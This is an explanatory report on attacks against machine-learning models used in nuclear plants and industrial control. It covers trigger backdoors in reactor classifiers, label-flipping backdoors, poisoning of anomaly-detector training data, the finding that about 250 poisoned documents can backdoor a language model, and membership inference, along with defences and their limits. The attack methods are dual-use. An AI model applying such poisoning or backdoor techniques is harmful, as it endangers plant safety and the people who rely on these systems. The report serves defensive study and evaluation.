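On a road, a trigger could be a sticker on a stop sign. In a reactor record, it is a fixed pattern of values across several measurements. The attack program works out this pattern from the model's own parameters, looking for values that strongly activate a part of the network linked to the attacker's target class. The attack then has three steps:

1. Add the trigger to some records and give all of them the target label, whatever event they really show.
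2. Mix them with clean records that keep their correct labels.
3. Train the existing model further on the mixture, adjusting only its last two layers.

The triggered records come from different events and have little in common except the trigger and the label, so training can lower the loss on them most easily by teaching the model to predict the label from the trigger. Training on the clean records preserves the rest of the model's behaviour, because misclassifying them would raise the loss.

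INL's first trials on Asherah data were less reliable. Spirito, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics*, write that the attack initially worked in about 75% of trials when the target was "transient" and 50% when it was "steady state". After they corrected the program, it worked in all 18 further trials. The choice of measurements for the trigger made little difference, but triggers that covered only a few measurements tended to lower accuracy on clean records, which could reveal the attack.

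### The feedwater-pump test

Feedwater pumps supply the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The attackers' target class was "feedwater pump trip" in one GPWR test and "normal operation" in another. The table gives the results in per cent, including those of a defence discussed below.

| Target class | Measure | Before attack | After attack | After retraining on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
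| Feedwater pump trip | Clean records classified correctly | 79.1 | 82.8 | 79.7 |
| Feedwater pump trip | Triggered records assigned to target | 3.6 | 98.4 | 6.4 |
| Normal operation | Clean records classified correctly | 81.9 | 83.3 | 81.8 |
| Normal operation | Triggered records assigned to target | 88.9 | 99.9 | 88.9 |

In the feedwater test, the attack raised the share of triggered records assigned to the target class from 3.6% to 98.4%. Accuracy on clean records also rose, from 79.1% to 82.8%, probably because the attack included extra training on clean data.

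Engineers normally validate a new model by comparing it with the old one on clean records. Here they would see an improvement of almost four points and have good reason to install the new version. The test records do not contain the trigger, and nobody is likely to find the right combination of values by accident.

Testing on data from the attacker would be even worse, because the test labels would also be false. On the mixed data, measured accuracy rose from 60.6% to 87.1%. Errors in live operation might not raise suspicion either, because the model still misclassifies about one in six clean records.

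The normal-operation test is harder to interpret. According to the published figures, the original model already classified 88.9% of the triggered records as normal, so the backdoor could add little. But Spirito and colleagues also report that the original model was 63.6% accurate on the mixed data, which is impossible if it was 81.9% accurate on records without the trigger and 88.9% accurate on those with it. The other results imply that about a quarter of the mixed records carried the trigger. If that was also true here, the 88.9% should be around 10%, and the attack was much more effective than it appears from the table.

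The Asherah results are clearer evidence that a backdoor can hide a transient. The share of triggered records classified as steady state rose from 51% to 100%, while accuracy on clean records stayed at 99%. The initial 51% is about what you would expect if half the records were steady-state and the trigger had no effect on the original model.

A routine test can sometimes reveal the attack. On a set of clothing images, for example, the attack cut accuracy on clean data from 82.5% to 72.5%.

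### False transients and hidden ones

In their 2022 study, Spirito and colleagues say that operators may shut down a healthy reactor if the model reports a transient during steady operation, or fail to respond if it reports steady operation during a transient. A classifier with several classes could also name the wrong transient, and they warn that operators might then take the wrong action. How far any of these errors could develop depends on the plant's other protection layers.

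The 2023 study illustrates the first error with a fictional employee who opposes nuclear power. He takes a job at a plant, where he is in charge of collecting new training data. He steals a copy of the model, designs a trigger and gives his colleagues a data set in which every triggered record is labelled "transient". They retrain the model, find it as accurate as the old one and install it. About a month later he feeds in triggered data, and the operators shut the reactor down.

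The story gives few details about that last step, which is a serious obstacle in practice. The attacker needs access twice, first to the training data and later to the live readings. Someone who has a copy of the model and can falsify live readings may not need a backdoor. In a separate test of evasion, small changes calculated from the model's parameters cut the accuracy of a GPWR classifier from 87% to 32%. However, the attacker has to calculate those changes separately for each record, while a backdoor trigger can be reused.

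### Retraining, weight inspection and input screening

The first defence is to retrain the model on data known to be clean. The researchers set aside a fifth of the GPWR training records for this and retrained every layer of the model on them in ten passes. In the feedwater test, the share of triggered records that the model assigned to the target class fell from 98.4% to 6.4%, close to the original 3.6%.

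In the normal-operation test, the share returned to exactly 88.86%, its value before the attack. Spirito and colleagues report several such exact matches, say this "raises some concerns" and say they will investigate. The accuracy on clean records changed slightly, so the match cannot have come from simply reloading the original model.

A plant using this defence would not know whether it had worked, because it would not have the trigger to test with. It would also need data it could trust. The study advises developers to retrain continually before putting a model into use, but in its own fictional example the backdoor gets in through retraining.

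The second defence looks for traces of the attack in the model's last layer, which has a set of weights for each class. Earlier research suggested that the target class would have an unusually high average weight. On GPWR models, this test succeeded only a few times.

The researchers then compared the last-layer weights in clean and backdoored models and found a wider range in the backdoored ones. They first write that the mean was higher too, but their published figures for GPWR show that it fell from −0.061 to −0.114 in one pair of models and from −0.055 to −0.131 in another. They later correctly describe the averages as lower. The mistake matters because they advise companies to compare the weights before and after an upgrade and to be suspicious of an increase.

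A simple classifier that used only the mean to identify backdoored models scored 100% in 15 of 20 tests and at worst 88%. Spirito and colleagues call the perfect scores strange and say they need closer examination. One possible explanation is that any further training changes the last layer. A fair comparison would need clean models given the same amount of extra training on clean data. The attack also changed only the last two layers, so an attacker who spread the changes over the whole network might leave a weaker trace.

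The third defence screens the inputs with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on clean data should reconstruct triggered records poorly. In a test on equal numbers of clean and triggered GPWR records, it caught all the triggered ones and classified 95.6% of all records correctly. Its errors were all false alarms, on about 8.7% of the clean records. At that rate, a plant that checked one record a minute would get about 125 false alarms a day.

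With a stronger trigger, accuracy reached 99.99%. But the researchers set the alarm threshold by eye, after plotting the errors for clean and triggered records together, and they used a different threshold for each trigger. A defender who had never seen the trigger could not set a threshold this way. The researchers also warn against simply discarding the records that the autoencoder flags, because some could show a real transient.

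### The poisoning attack that INL did not finish

Spirito and colleagues also wanted to try targeted poisoning without a trigger, which would remove the need to tamper with live readings. The attacker picks a record that the model will meet in use and adds slightly altered records of another class to the training data. The altered records still look like their own class to a person, but they lie close to the target in the model's internal representation. Training on them shifts the boundary between the classes so that the model misclassifies the target.

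The team chose a method called Bullseye Polytope, which surrounds the target with several such records. Its inventors had reported that it succeeded 51% of the time in one test on photographs of cars, compared with 34% for an earlier method. The INL team struggled with poorly documented code and an example that chose classes at random. They generated the poisoned records, but the study ended before they trained a model on them, so it offers no evidence that the attack works on reactor data.

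### Backdoors made from labels alone

INL's backdoor attack used the model's parameters, altered both measurements and labels, and retrained the model directly. A contractor who can edit only the label column could change the labels but could not do the rest. The 2022 study tested a label-flipping attack, but that attack was meant to lower overall accuracy.

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that changing labels alone can be enough to plant a backdoor in an image classifier. They changed 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and achieved an attack success rate of 99.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 1.8 percentage points. They tested the attack, called FLIP, on three image data sets and four types of network. Their examples of possible attackers are crowd workers who label images and the supplier of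 a "teacher" model whose answers serve as labels for another model.

A model can learn to respond to a trigger that never appears in its training data. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* explains how FLIP achieves this. The attacker first trains "expert" models on a copy of the data with an ordinary backdoor, which includes both triggered images and false labels, and records how their parameters change during training. The attacker then looks for labels on the clean images that would make a new model's parameters change in much the same way.

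This search produces a set of scores for each image, one for every possible label. To turn them into a limited number of flips, the attacker calculates:

*s* = (highest score of any wrong label) − (score of the correct label)

The attacker relabels the images with the largest *s*, giving each one its highest-scoring wrong label. Of the 1,500 images relabelled to make the model classify triggered trucks as deer, 1,297 were trucks and 1,209 received the label "deer". A defender who checked only the trucks would miss about 200 false labels.

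The attacker still needs a copy of the training images to prepare the label flips, and has to get the trigger into the input once the model is in use. These experiments used images, and whether FLIP would work on records of 27 reactor measurements is an open question.

### Auditing the labels before training

FLIP leaves the images untouched, so a defender has to find the false labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* tested several ways to do this on CIFAR-10, with 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels flipped. Without a defence, the trained model classified 99.7% of trucks as deer when the trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole image. When the trigger was a small patch in one corner, the rate was only 32.4%, although Jha's team had reported 99.9% with patches in all four corners.

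An audit needs some measure of which images are alike. A neural network provides one, because it turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, before it chooses a class. Many defences use the features of a model trained on the suspect labels. The study shows why this is a bad idea, using a check that compares each label with those of its neighbours, as the relabelling defence does:

- With features from the poisoned model, the check had an AUC of 0.546 at finding the false labels in an attack that turned dogs into cats, barely better than guessing.
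- With features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels, the AUC was 0.967.
- With features from the same kind of network as the poisoned model, but trained on correct labels, it was 0.995.

The poisoned model had learned to fit the false labels, so it placed a dog labelled "cat" closer to the cats, where it no longer looked out of place. The third result rules out the type of network as the cause. The method that produced this result is not a usable defence, because anyone who has all the correct labels does not need an audit.

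The study then deleted the suspicious images and retrained the model. It compared SPECTRE, a defence that Jha's team recommends, with a "prototype" audit based on DINOv2. SPECTRE uses the poisoned model's features. The audit compares each image with the average image of every class and flags those that fit another class better than their own. Accuracy and attack success are in per cent.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
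|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5 | 99.7 |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 1.0 |
| Truck to deer | Prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.2 | 0.2 |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3 | 94.7 |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1 | 51.3 |
| Dog to cat | Prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.9 | 24.3 |

SPECTRE stopped the truck attack but deleted a fifth of the training examples in every class. A plant with 80 dangerous records in its training set would lose 16 of them, most of them probably genuine.

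Neither defence stopped the dog attack completely. Dogs and cats look alike, and 265 of the dog images could have been relabelled "cat" without conflicting with the labels of most of their neighbours, while no truck image could have been relabelled "deer" in this way. In a reactor classifier, the loss of one coolant pump and the loss of all of them might be similarly hard to tell apart.

A good detection score did not guarantee a safe model. In the dog attack, Confident Learning, a well-known method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUC than the prototype audit (0.959 against 0.951). But when both methods deleted the same number of images, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the prototype audit. The AUC measures the whole ranking of images, but an audit deletes only those at the top. An engineer choosing an audit should retrain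 the model and test it against a simulated attack.

An attacker who knows about the audit can also choose label flips that avoid it. Against such an attacker, the prototype audit found only 1.4% of the false labels, while the simpler neighbour check found 58.5% of the same labels. Under the same limit, 579 flips could escape the prototype audit, but only 5 could escape the neighbour check.

A plant's main difficulty is finding a suitable source of features. DINOv2 learned from web images that resemble those in CIFAR-10. According to the study, it may not work for industrial inspection, which was not tested. For pressures and flows, a plant would need a model trained on similar readings without the suspect labels. An autoencoder like INL's might work, but it would have to be trained on readings that nobody had tampered with.

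### What 250 poisoned documents can do to a language model

Spirito and colleagues list incident analysis, staff training and decision support among the possible uses of large language models in nuclear plants. These models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. A few malicious pages might have no effect among so many others.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added training documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. About 250 such documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish when a prompt contained the phrase, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times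 as much clean text as the smallest.

A large training set does not protect a plant's model, because an attacker does not have to control a fixed percentage of the text, and 250 documents are easy to write. The plant usually cannot inspect the text its supplier used. The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. A plant that fine-tunes a model on its own procedures and maintenance logs therefore has to control who can add documents to that collection, however large it is.

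The result does not show that 250 documents could make a model give plausible but dangerous advice. Operators would notice gibberish immediately, but they could miss a wrong valve position in an otherwise sensible answer. Teaching a model to make such an error only in the right circumstances may be harder than teaching it to produce gibberish. The attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters, and the trigger phrase has to appear in a question or document that the model reads. The largest model in the main experiment was small compared with today's leading systems, so the pattern may not hold for them.

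The number 250 is also no guide to how many false records it would take to compromise a reactor classifier. The poisoned documents contained the trigger itself, which label-only attacks cannot add to the training data. FLIP, a label-only attack, needed about 1,000 false labels among 50,000 images.

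## Attack data mixed into a plant's record of normal operation

Some detectors learn only from records of normal operation. Their training data has no labels to change, but every record in the archive is assumed to be normal, and often nobody checks whether it is. If the archive contains an unnoticed attack, the detector can learn to treat that attack as normal.

Attack data can get into a plant's record of normal operation without an intruder touching the archive. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, mention missing labels, incident times that don't match the readings, and careless merging of data exports as possible causes. Someone with access to the historian could also mix in attack data on purpose.

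Even the data sets that researchers use to compare detectors have this problem. According to *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026), 122 of the 259 files in a public collection from Yahoo contain anomalies in the part meant for training.

### How an autoencoder raises an alarm

An autoencoder, the kind of network INL used to screen inputs, compresses a record into fewer numbers and rebuilds it from them. Training adjusts the network to make the rebuilt readings as close as possible to the originals. The compressed version cannot hold every possible combination of readings, so the network has to rely on patterns in its training data.

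Suppose a pump's pressure and flow normally rise and fall together, and engineers scale both readings to run from 0 to 1. A normal record might be (0.5, 0.5). The autoencoder can store it as the single number 0.5 and rebuild both readings exactly. If something blocks the outlet, the record might be (0.9, 0.1). Each reading is within its usual range, so a limit on pressure or flow alone would not catch the fault. But the autoencoder can store only one number for both readings. If it stores 0.5, it rebuilds (0.5, 0.5) and is wrong by 0.4 on each. This gap is the reconstruction error, and the detector raises an alarm when the error passes a threshold.

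The detector in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) takes the largest error across all sensors at each moment. Because a plant has dozens of sensors and short spikes are common, the detector raises an alarm only if that error stays above the threshold for a whole window, such as the last ten readings.

### A threshold set on contaminated data

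Engineers can set the threshold from the errors on the training records, commonly at the mean plus three standard deviations. If clean errors have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold is 1.0 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, and an attack with an error of 2.0 raises the alarm.

Now suppose that 5% of the training records come from an unnoticed attack, each with an error of 3.0. The mean rises only to 1.1, but the standard deviation more than doubles, to 0.48, because the attack errors are far from the rest. The threshold becomes about 2.5. The same attack would still raise the alarm, but a milder one with an error of 2.0 would now go undetected.

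Some other rules do worse. A threshold set at the 99th percentile of the training errors would be about 1.5 on the clean data but 3.0 on the contaminated data, because the top 5% of errors there all come from the attack.

These figures hold only if the autoencoder itself stays the same. In practice, training lowers the error on every record in the archive, including the attack records, and a flexible network may learn to rebuild them. If training cut the milder attack's error from 2.0 to 1.4, the attack would go undetected even at the original threshold of 1.6.

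### Eleven detectors on data from a water-treatment testbed

Ozbek's team measured how badly contamination damages the model, using data from SWaT, a scaled-down water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. SWaT has real pumps, tanks and sensors, unlike the simulated waterworks in the label-flipping study. After cleaning, the data set had 449,919 records, each with 44 measurements, and about 12% of the records were from attacks.

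The researchers trained 11 kinds of detector on normal records only, then retrained them on contaminated data. To contaminate the data, they added randomly chosen attack records, added the attack records closest to the average normal record, or added random noise to some of the normal records. The contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training set. At one reading a second, 1% is about 46 minutes of data.

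The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of attack records a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real. A perfect score is 1. The lowest score is the worst result across all types and amounts of contamination, calculated from the published losses.

| Detector | Attack records missed, clean training | F1, clean training | Lowest F1, contaminated training |
|---|---|---|---|
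| Autoencoder for sequences (LSTM-AE) | 20% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | 14% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector (ABOD) | 20% | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | 20% | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | 23% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | 29% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 31% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histograms (HBOS) | 34% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Clusters (CBLOF) | 39% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
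| Isolation forest | 42% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Robust covariance (MCD) | 32% | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The F1 scores of LOF, ABOD and KNN fell the furthest. With only 1% of random attack records added, they dropped by more than half. At their worst, these three detectors did no better than one that flagged every record as an attack, which would score about 0.22 on this data. All three compare a new reading with the training records closest to it, so a few attack records in the training data can make similar attacks look normal.

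The most robust detectors summarise the training data more broadly. PCA, for example, finds the main directions in which all the readings vary together and measures how far a new record departs from them. A small share of attack records barely changes those directions. But Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier research in which carefully designed poisoning distorted PCA detectors, so PCA's stability here applies only to contamination that wasn't optimised to distort it.

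They consider PCA and the one-class SVM the best compromise. PCA trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 117 for the autoencoder. With clean training data, PCA missed 31% of attack records and the autoencoder missed 20%, but PCA's performance fell only slightly when the training data contained attacks. The isolation forest's performance did not fall, but it missed 42% of attack records even with clean training data.

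Several features of the experiment affect how far these results apply:

- The researchers split most of the data at random, so an attack record added to the training set could be seconds away from a nearly identical one in the test set. This probably exaggerates the damage to detectors such as KNN, unless an attacker repeats an earlier attack.
- They set every threshold on separate, correctly labelled data that included attacks. The results therefore leave out the threshold shift in the example above, and few plants have recorded attacks to use in this way.
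- The random noise did little damage, but it was small, at 15% of each measurement's usual variation. A sensor that is consistently wrong in one direction could do more harm.

### Retraining on the readings that raised no alarm

Engineers can at least check an archive before a one-off training run, but a detector that retrains to keep up with drift takes in new data all the time. The drift can be severe. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites a comparison of two data sets recorded at different times on the same testbed, where the process had drifted so much that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data.

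An obvious precaution is to leave out any record that raised an alarm. This keeps out sudden, large anomalies but not gradual ones. In the threshold example, suppose that attack records make up 10% of each new training set and always stay just below the current threshold. The first retraining raises the threshold from 1.6 to 1.84 and the second raises it to 2.03, so the attack with an error of 2.0 passes. If the autoencoder itself does not change, the threshold approaches

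1 + 0.6 / √(1 − 10*f*)

where *f* is the attack records' share of the training set. At 5%, the threshold levels off at about 1.85 and the attack is still caught. At 10% or more there is no upper limit. The precaution therefore works well against a small amount of contamination and fails against a larger amount spread over several rounds.

Kravchik's group tested gradual poisoning of autoencoders on SWaT data in two studies, published within a year of each other, that reached opposite conclusions. In both studies, the attacker knows everything about the detector and falsifies one sensor. The controller and the detector receive the same false value, and only readings that raise no alarm enter the training set.

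Kravchik and Shabtai reported in *Can't Boil This Frog* (February 2020) that the detector withstood all ten attacks at full size. Most of the false readings were far outside the normal range, and the detector could not learn to accept them without raising false alarms on genuine data. Scaled-down versions of four attacks did pass, one without any poisoning. Adding two related signals to the model stopped the three that used poisoning, and a lower threshold stopped the other. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors are hard to manipulate.

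The December paper, which Battista Biggio co-authored, tested seven attacks on tank-level sensors, each against detectors that used four different lengths of data. The simpler of two poisoning methods succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations and the other in 20.

The choice of attacks probably explains much of the difference. The December study left out the three largest attacks from February. It recreated the other seven on normal data because the true tank levels during the original attacks were unknown. No false reading differed from the true one by more than the width of the sensor's normal range. The detector therefore had less to learn. Extra signals were a weaker defence than they had seemed, since two of the attacks succeeded against the same four signals that had blocked much smaller versions in February.

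The later result is more relevant to safety. A false low-level reading can make a full tank overflow, and the same reading is normal at other times.

Poisoning a plant's record of normal operation is slow and conspicuous. Kravchik and colleagues often needed more poisoned data than there was original training data, which gives operators time to notice and lets normal drift undo some of the effect. A working control system also reacts to false readings, which recorded data cannot capture. For their 2022 study, they included this reaction by simulating the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. The control system's response can make the poisoning easier to detect and the eventual attack less effective, and they describe such systems as challenging to poison.

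The December paper also tested three ways to make poisoning harder. Lowering the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 made several attacks fail, and on SWaT the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms. Using longer stretches of data also helped, and F1 fell only from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. The third method was to run two detectors side by side, one on short stretches and one on long ones. On artificial signals, one attack needed at most eight poisoned samples to succeed against either detector alone, but 62 to succeed against the pair.

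### Corrupted records in a replay buffer

Retraining a neural network only on new data can cause it to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers often prevent this by keeping a small sample of old records, called the replay buffer, and mixing it into every later round of training. A false record in the buffer can keep affecting the model long after the data it came from has left the main training set.

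Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) attacked such a buffer in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*. Their model classifies computer-network traffic, not plant readings, as harmless or as one of seven kinds of attack. It learned the eight classes in four rounds, two at a time. Its final accuracy was 0.5% without a buffer, 99.5% with a buffer holding 1% of the training records from each class, and 99.9% with one holding 10%.

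The researchers then gave every record in the buffer a wrong label. Accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%, even with the smallest buffer. The "1%" in the study's summary is the size of the buffer, so it does not mean that 1% false labels are enough to ruin a model.

The poisoned model probably learned the newest classes and got nearly everything else wrong, although Ariffin's team argues that it could not learn even those classes. The newest classes make up 0.52% of the test records, almost exactly the share the model classified correctly. A fully corrupted buffer was therefore about as bad as having no buffer.

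An engineer would notice this failure immediately. The second attack was a backdoor triggered by the timing of network packets. The researchers added the trigger to some stored attack records and labelled them harmless. Overall accuracy stayed between 97.8% and 99.9%, but the model classified 95% to 100% of triggered attacks as harmless in six of nine measurements. The other three gave impossible success rates of 150% to 220%, which Ariffin and colleagues attribute to small samples and to triggers left in the test data from earlier rounds.

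The attacker corrupted the buffer again after every round, so these experiments do not show how long a single corruption would last. The study cites earlier work in which a backdoor persisted through later rounds after an attacker poisoned only one round's data. Its own experiments tested no defences.

### Following real changes in the plant

Every defence against contamination must account for real changes in the plant, which can look just like an attack. Suppose the 5% of records with an error of 3.0 came from a new backup pump instead of an intruder. The threshold would still rise to 2.5, but in this case the detector should adapt to the change.

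A robust threshold replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with a measure based on the typical distance from the median, so a few extreme errors have little effect on it. In the example, it would be about 1.65, and the attack with an error of 2.0 would raise the alarm. But every record from the new pump would also raise the alarm, about 72 times a day at one record a minute, until engineers retrained the model. A robust threshold also doesn't help if the autoencoder has learned to rebuild the attack.

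Other methods protect the model itself. In *CLEANet*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025) adjust each record's weight in training according to its reconstruction error, much as a robust loss limits the influence of a false label. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) recommends cleaning the data first, which lets a plant use any ordinary detector and avoids the extra computation of robust training. With either approach, as with robust losses, the model may never learn rare but legitimate conditions, such as a start-up.

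A detector may be able to keep adapting and still tolerate some contamination. *COMET* (2026) describes a detector that updates itself in use and compares new readings with several stored examples. It remained robust on four of five data sets when up to a quarter of the training data was contaminated. However, the contamination consisted of artificial jumps and ramps. Ozbek's team instead used records from the same attacks that appeared in the test, and in that study the detectors that rely on nearby examples did worst.

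A plant could instead freeze a set of trusted data and train only on that. This keeps new contamination out, but the detector will become less accurate as the process drifts. Any attack data already in the frozen set also stays there. The detector in *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* can tolerate some anomalies in its reference data, but clean data was always in the majority in the controlled test.

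Frozen data seems more useful for testing than for training. The plant could keep a locked set of normal and attack recordings with carefully checked labels, and test every retrained detector on it before installation. In the gradual-poisoning example, a recorded attack with an error of 2.0 would trigger the alarm after the first retraining but not after the second, so engineers would reject the second model. The detector could still keep learning from new data.

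This test covers only attacks similar to the recorded ones, and a major change to the plant would make the recordings outdated. To decide which new readings to trust, engineers would then need evidence from outside the data, such as a work order for a new pump or a gauge on a different network from the suspect sensor.

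## Membership inference: the hospital-records experiment and its successors

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's hospital file, and wants to know whether it is a member of the training set.

Membership in the training data can be sensitive even if the attacker already knows everything in the record. If a clinic trains a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a man's record was in the training data learns that he has HIV. Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, trace the idea to genetics research published in 2008. An attacker could tell whether a person was one of a study's patients by comparing that person's genes with the published averages for those patients and for the general population.

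### Shadow models

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) brought the attack to machine learning. Its most sensitive data set held 67,330 records of hospital stays in Texas. Each record has 6,170 yes-or-no entries for details such as diagnoses, causes of injury and the patient's age. The target model learned from 10,000 of these records to predict the patient's main procedure from among the 100 most common. The attacker has black-box access to the model and sees a confidence score for each procedure.

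The attack has five steps:

1. Collect records from the same population as the target's training data.
2. Train several "shadow models" on parts of this collection, using the same algorithm or cloud service as the target. For the hospital data, Shokri and colleagues trained ten.
3. Send each shadow model its own training records and an equal number of records it did not train on. Label the outputs "in" and "out".
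4. Train an attack classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart, with a separate one for each procedure.
5. Send the candidate record to the target model and pass the resulting scores to the attack classifier.

The attacker knows which records went into the shadow models, and so can use them to train the classifier. What the classifier learns carries over to the real target if models trained the same way on similar data overfit in similar ways.

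Shokri and colleagues attacked two models trained on the hospital data. They tested equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right half the time. Against a model built by Google's cloud service, the attack was correct for 65.7% of the records it labelled as members, and for more than 20 of the 100 procedures the figure was above 85%. Against a neural network the researchers trained themselves, the attack identified 95% of the members and was correct for 77% of the records it labelled as members.

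An attacker may not have records similar to the target's training data. In tests on shopping histories, 93.5% of accusations were correct when the shadow models learned from real records, and 79.5% when the attacker knew only how often people bought each product. The attacker could also generate records by querying the target. A program started with a random record, changed some entries and kept the changes that raised the target's confidence, which took an average of 156 queries per record. With these generated records, 89.6% of accusations were correct, but the attack found only about half of the members and failed on some classes that each made up less than 0.6% of the training data. Records of rare faults in a plant could be just as hard to imitate.

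### Overfitting and the number of classes

The Google-trained hospital model classified 67% of its training records correctly but only 52% of other records. The table compares it with other models from the same service. All figures are in per cent, except the number of classes.

| Data | Classes | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on other records | Correct accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
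| Census incomes | 2 | 84.8 | 84.2 | 50.3 |
| Shopping histories | 2 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 50.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 98.4 | 92.8 | 51.7 |
| Shopping histories | 10 | 99.9 | 86.6 | 55.0 |
| Shopping histories | 20 | 100 | 78.1 | 59.0 |
| Hospital stays | 100 | 66.8 | 51.7 | 65.7 |
| Shopping histories | 50 | 100 | 69.3 | 86.0 |
| Shopping histories | 100 | 99.9 | 65.9 | 93.5 |

The attack generally worked better when the gap between the two accuracies was larger. But the hospital model leaked more than the 20-class shopping model despite a smaller gap (15 points against 22), probably in part because it had more classes. A model with 100 classes gives the attacker 100 scores, while a model with two effectively gives only one, because the second score is 1 minus the first. A pump model that only answers "normal" or "dangerous" should therefore leak little to this particular attack. The type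 of model also matters. An Amazon model overfitted more than Google's on the same shopping data but leaked less.

Hiding the scores, one of the defences on ForHumanity's list, helped only partly. When the researchers' own hospital model returned only its top answer, the attack's accuracy fell from 83% to 73%. The model still misclassified members differently from non-members. Regularisation, which penalises large parameters to reduce overfitting, cut the attack's accuracy to 66% and raised the model's accuracy on new records from 55% to 56%. A stronger penalty reduced the attack to near guessing, but cut the model's accuracy to 35%.

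### A threshold on the loss

Shadow models take time to train, but *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) showed that a much simpler attack does almost as well. The attacker calculates the model's loss on the candidate record and classifies the record as a member if the loss is low. In the earlier example, an overfitted model gave a probability of 0.99 on a training record and 0.90 on a similar new one. The corresponding losses are about 0.01 and 0.11, so a threshold of 0.05 separates them.

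An even cruder version labels a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. Yeom and colleagues prove that its true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate by exactly the gap between the model's training and test accuracy. Against Google's hospital model, the two rates would be 66.8% and 51.7%. With equal numbers of members and non-members, about 56% of its "member" labels would be correct, compared with 65.7% for the shadow-model attack.

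Overfitting is enough to make a model reveal which records it was trained on, but it isn't necessary. Yeom and colleagues designed a malicious training program that adds scrambled copies of the training records, using a secret key to determine both the scrambling and the labels. Anyone with the key can scramble a candidate record in the same way, send it to the model and check whether the answer matches the secret label. In tests on image classifiers, this identified the training records and barely reduced the classifiers' accuracy. A plant that gets its training code from a supplier could miss such a program if it checked only for overfitting.

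### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers often judged these attacks by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of members correctly identified and the share of non-members correctly identified. This measure is a poor guide when members are rare, for example when only 1,000 of the 100,000 candidate records an attacker tests are members.

| | Cautious attack | Indiscriminate attack |
|---|---|---|
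| True-positive rate | 10% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 40% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55% | 60% |
| Members accused | 100 | 600 |
| Non-members accused | 99 | 39,600 |
| Accusations that are right | 50% | 1.5% |

The indiscriminate attack has the higher balanced accuracy, but its positive results are almost worthless. The attack on the researchers' own hospital model has the same problem. Its published results imply a false-positive rate of about 28%, so if 1% of candidates were members, only about 3% of its positive results would be correct.

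Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, found that the loss threshold fails in this way. They trained a network on half of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and it classified 92% of new images correctly. The loss attack had a balanced accuracy of 60%, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members. Only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were members, although these should have been the most certain cases. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, so the attack could rule images out of the training set but hardly ever confirm that one was in it.

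Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. An attack that identifies a few people with near certainty is harmful even if it can only guess about everyone else. False positives also matter when membership inference is a step in a larger attack. To extract training data, for example, an attacker can generate many candidate records and keep those that appear to be members.

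### A separate test for each record

The loss threshold fails because a model gives easy records, such as a typical photograph of a truck, a low loss whether or not it trained on them. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that early attacks used one threshold for all records, and that setting a separate threshold for each record makes the attacks much stronger.

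LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues propose, does this with shadow models. The attacker trains many of them, some with the candidate record and some without. Each model gives the record's correct label a confidence score *p*, which the attacker converts to

*φ* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On this scale, the scores approximately follow a bell curve. The attacker works out the mean and spread of *φ* for the models that trained on the record ("in") and for those that did not ("out"), then queries the target and calculates

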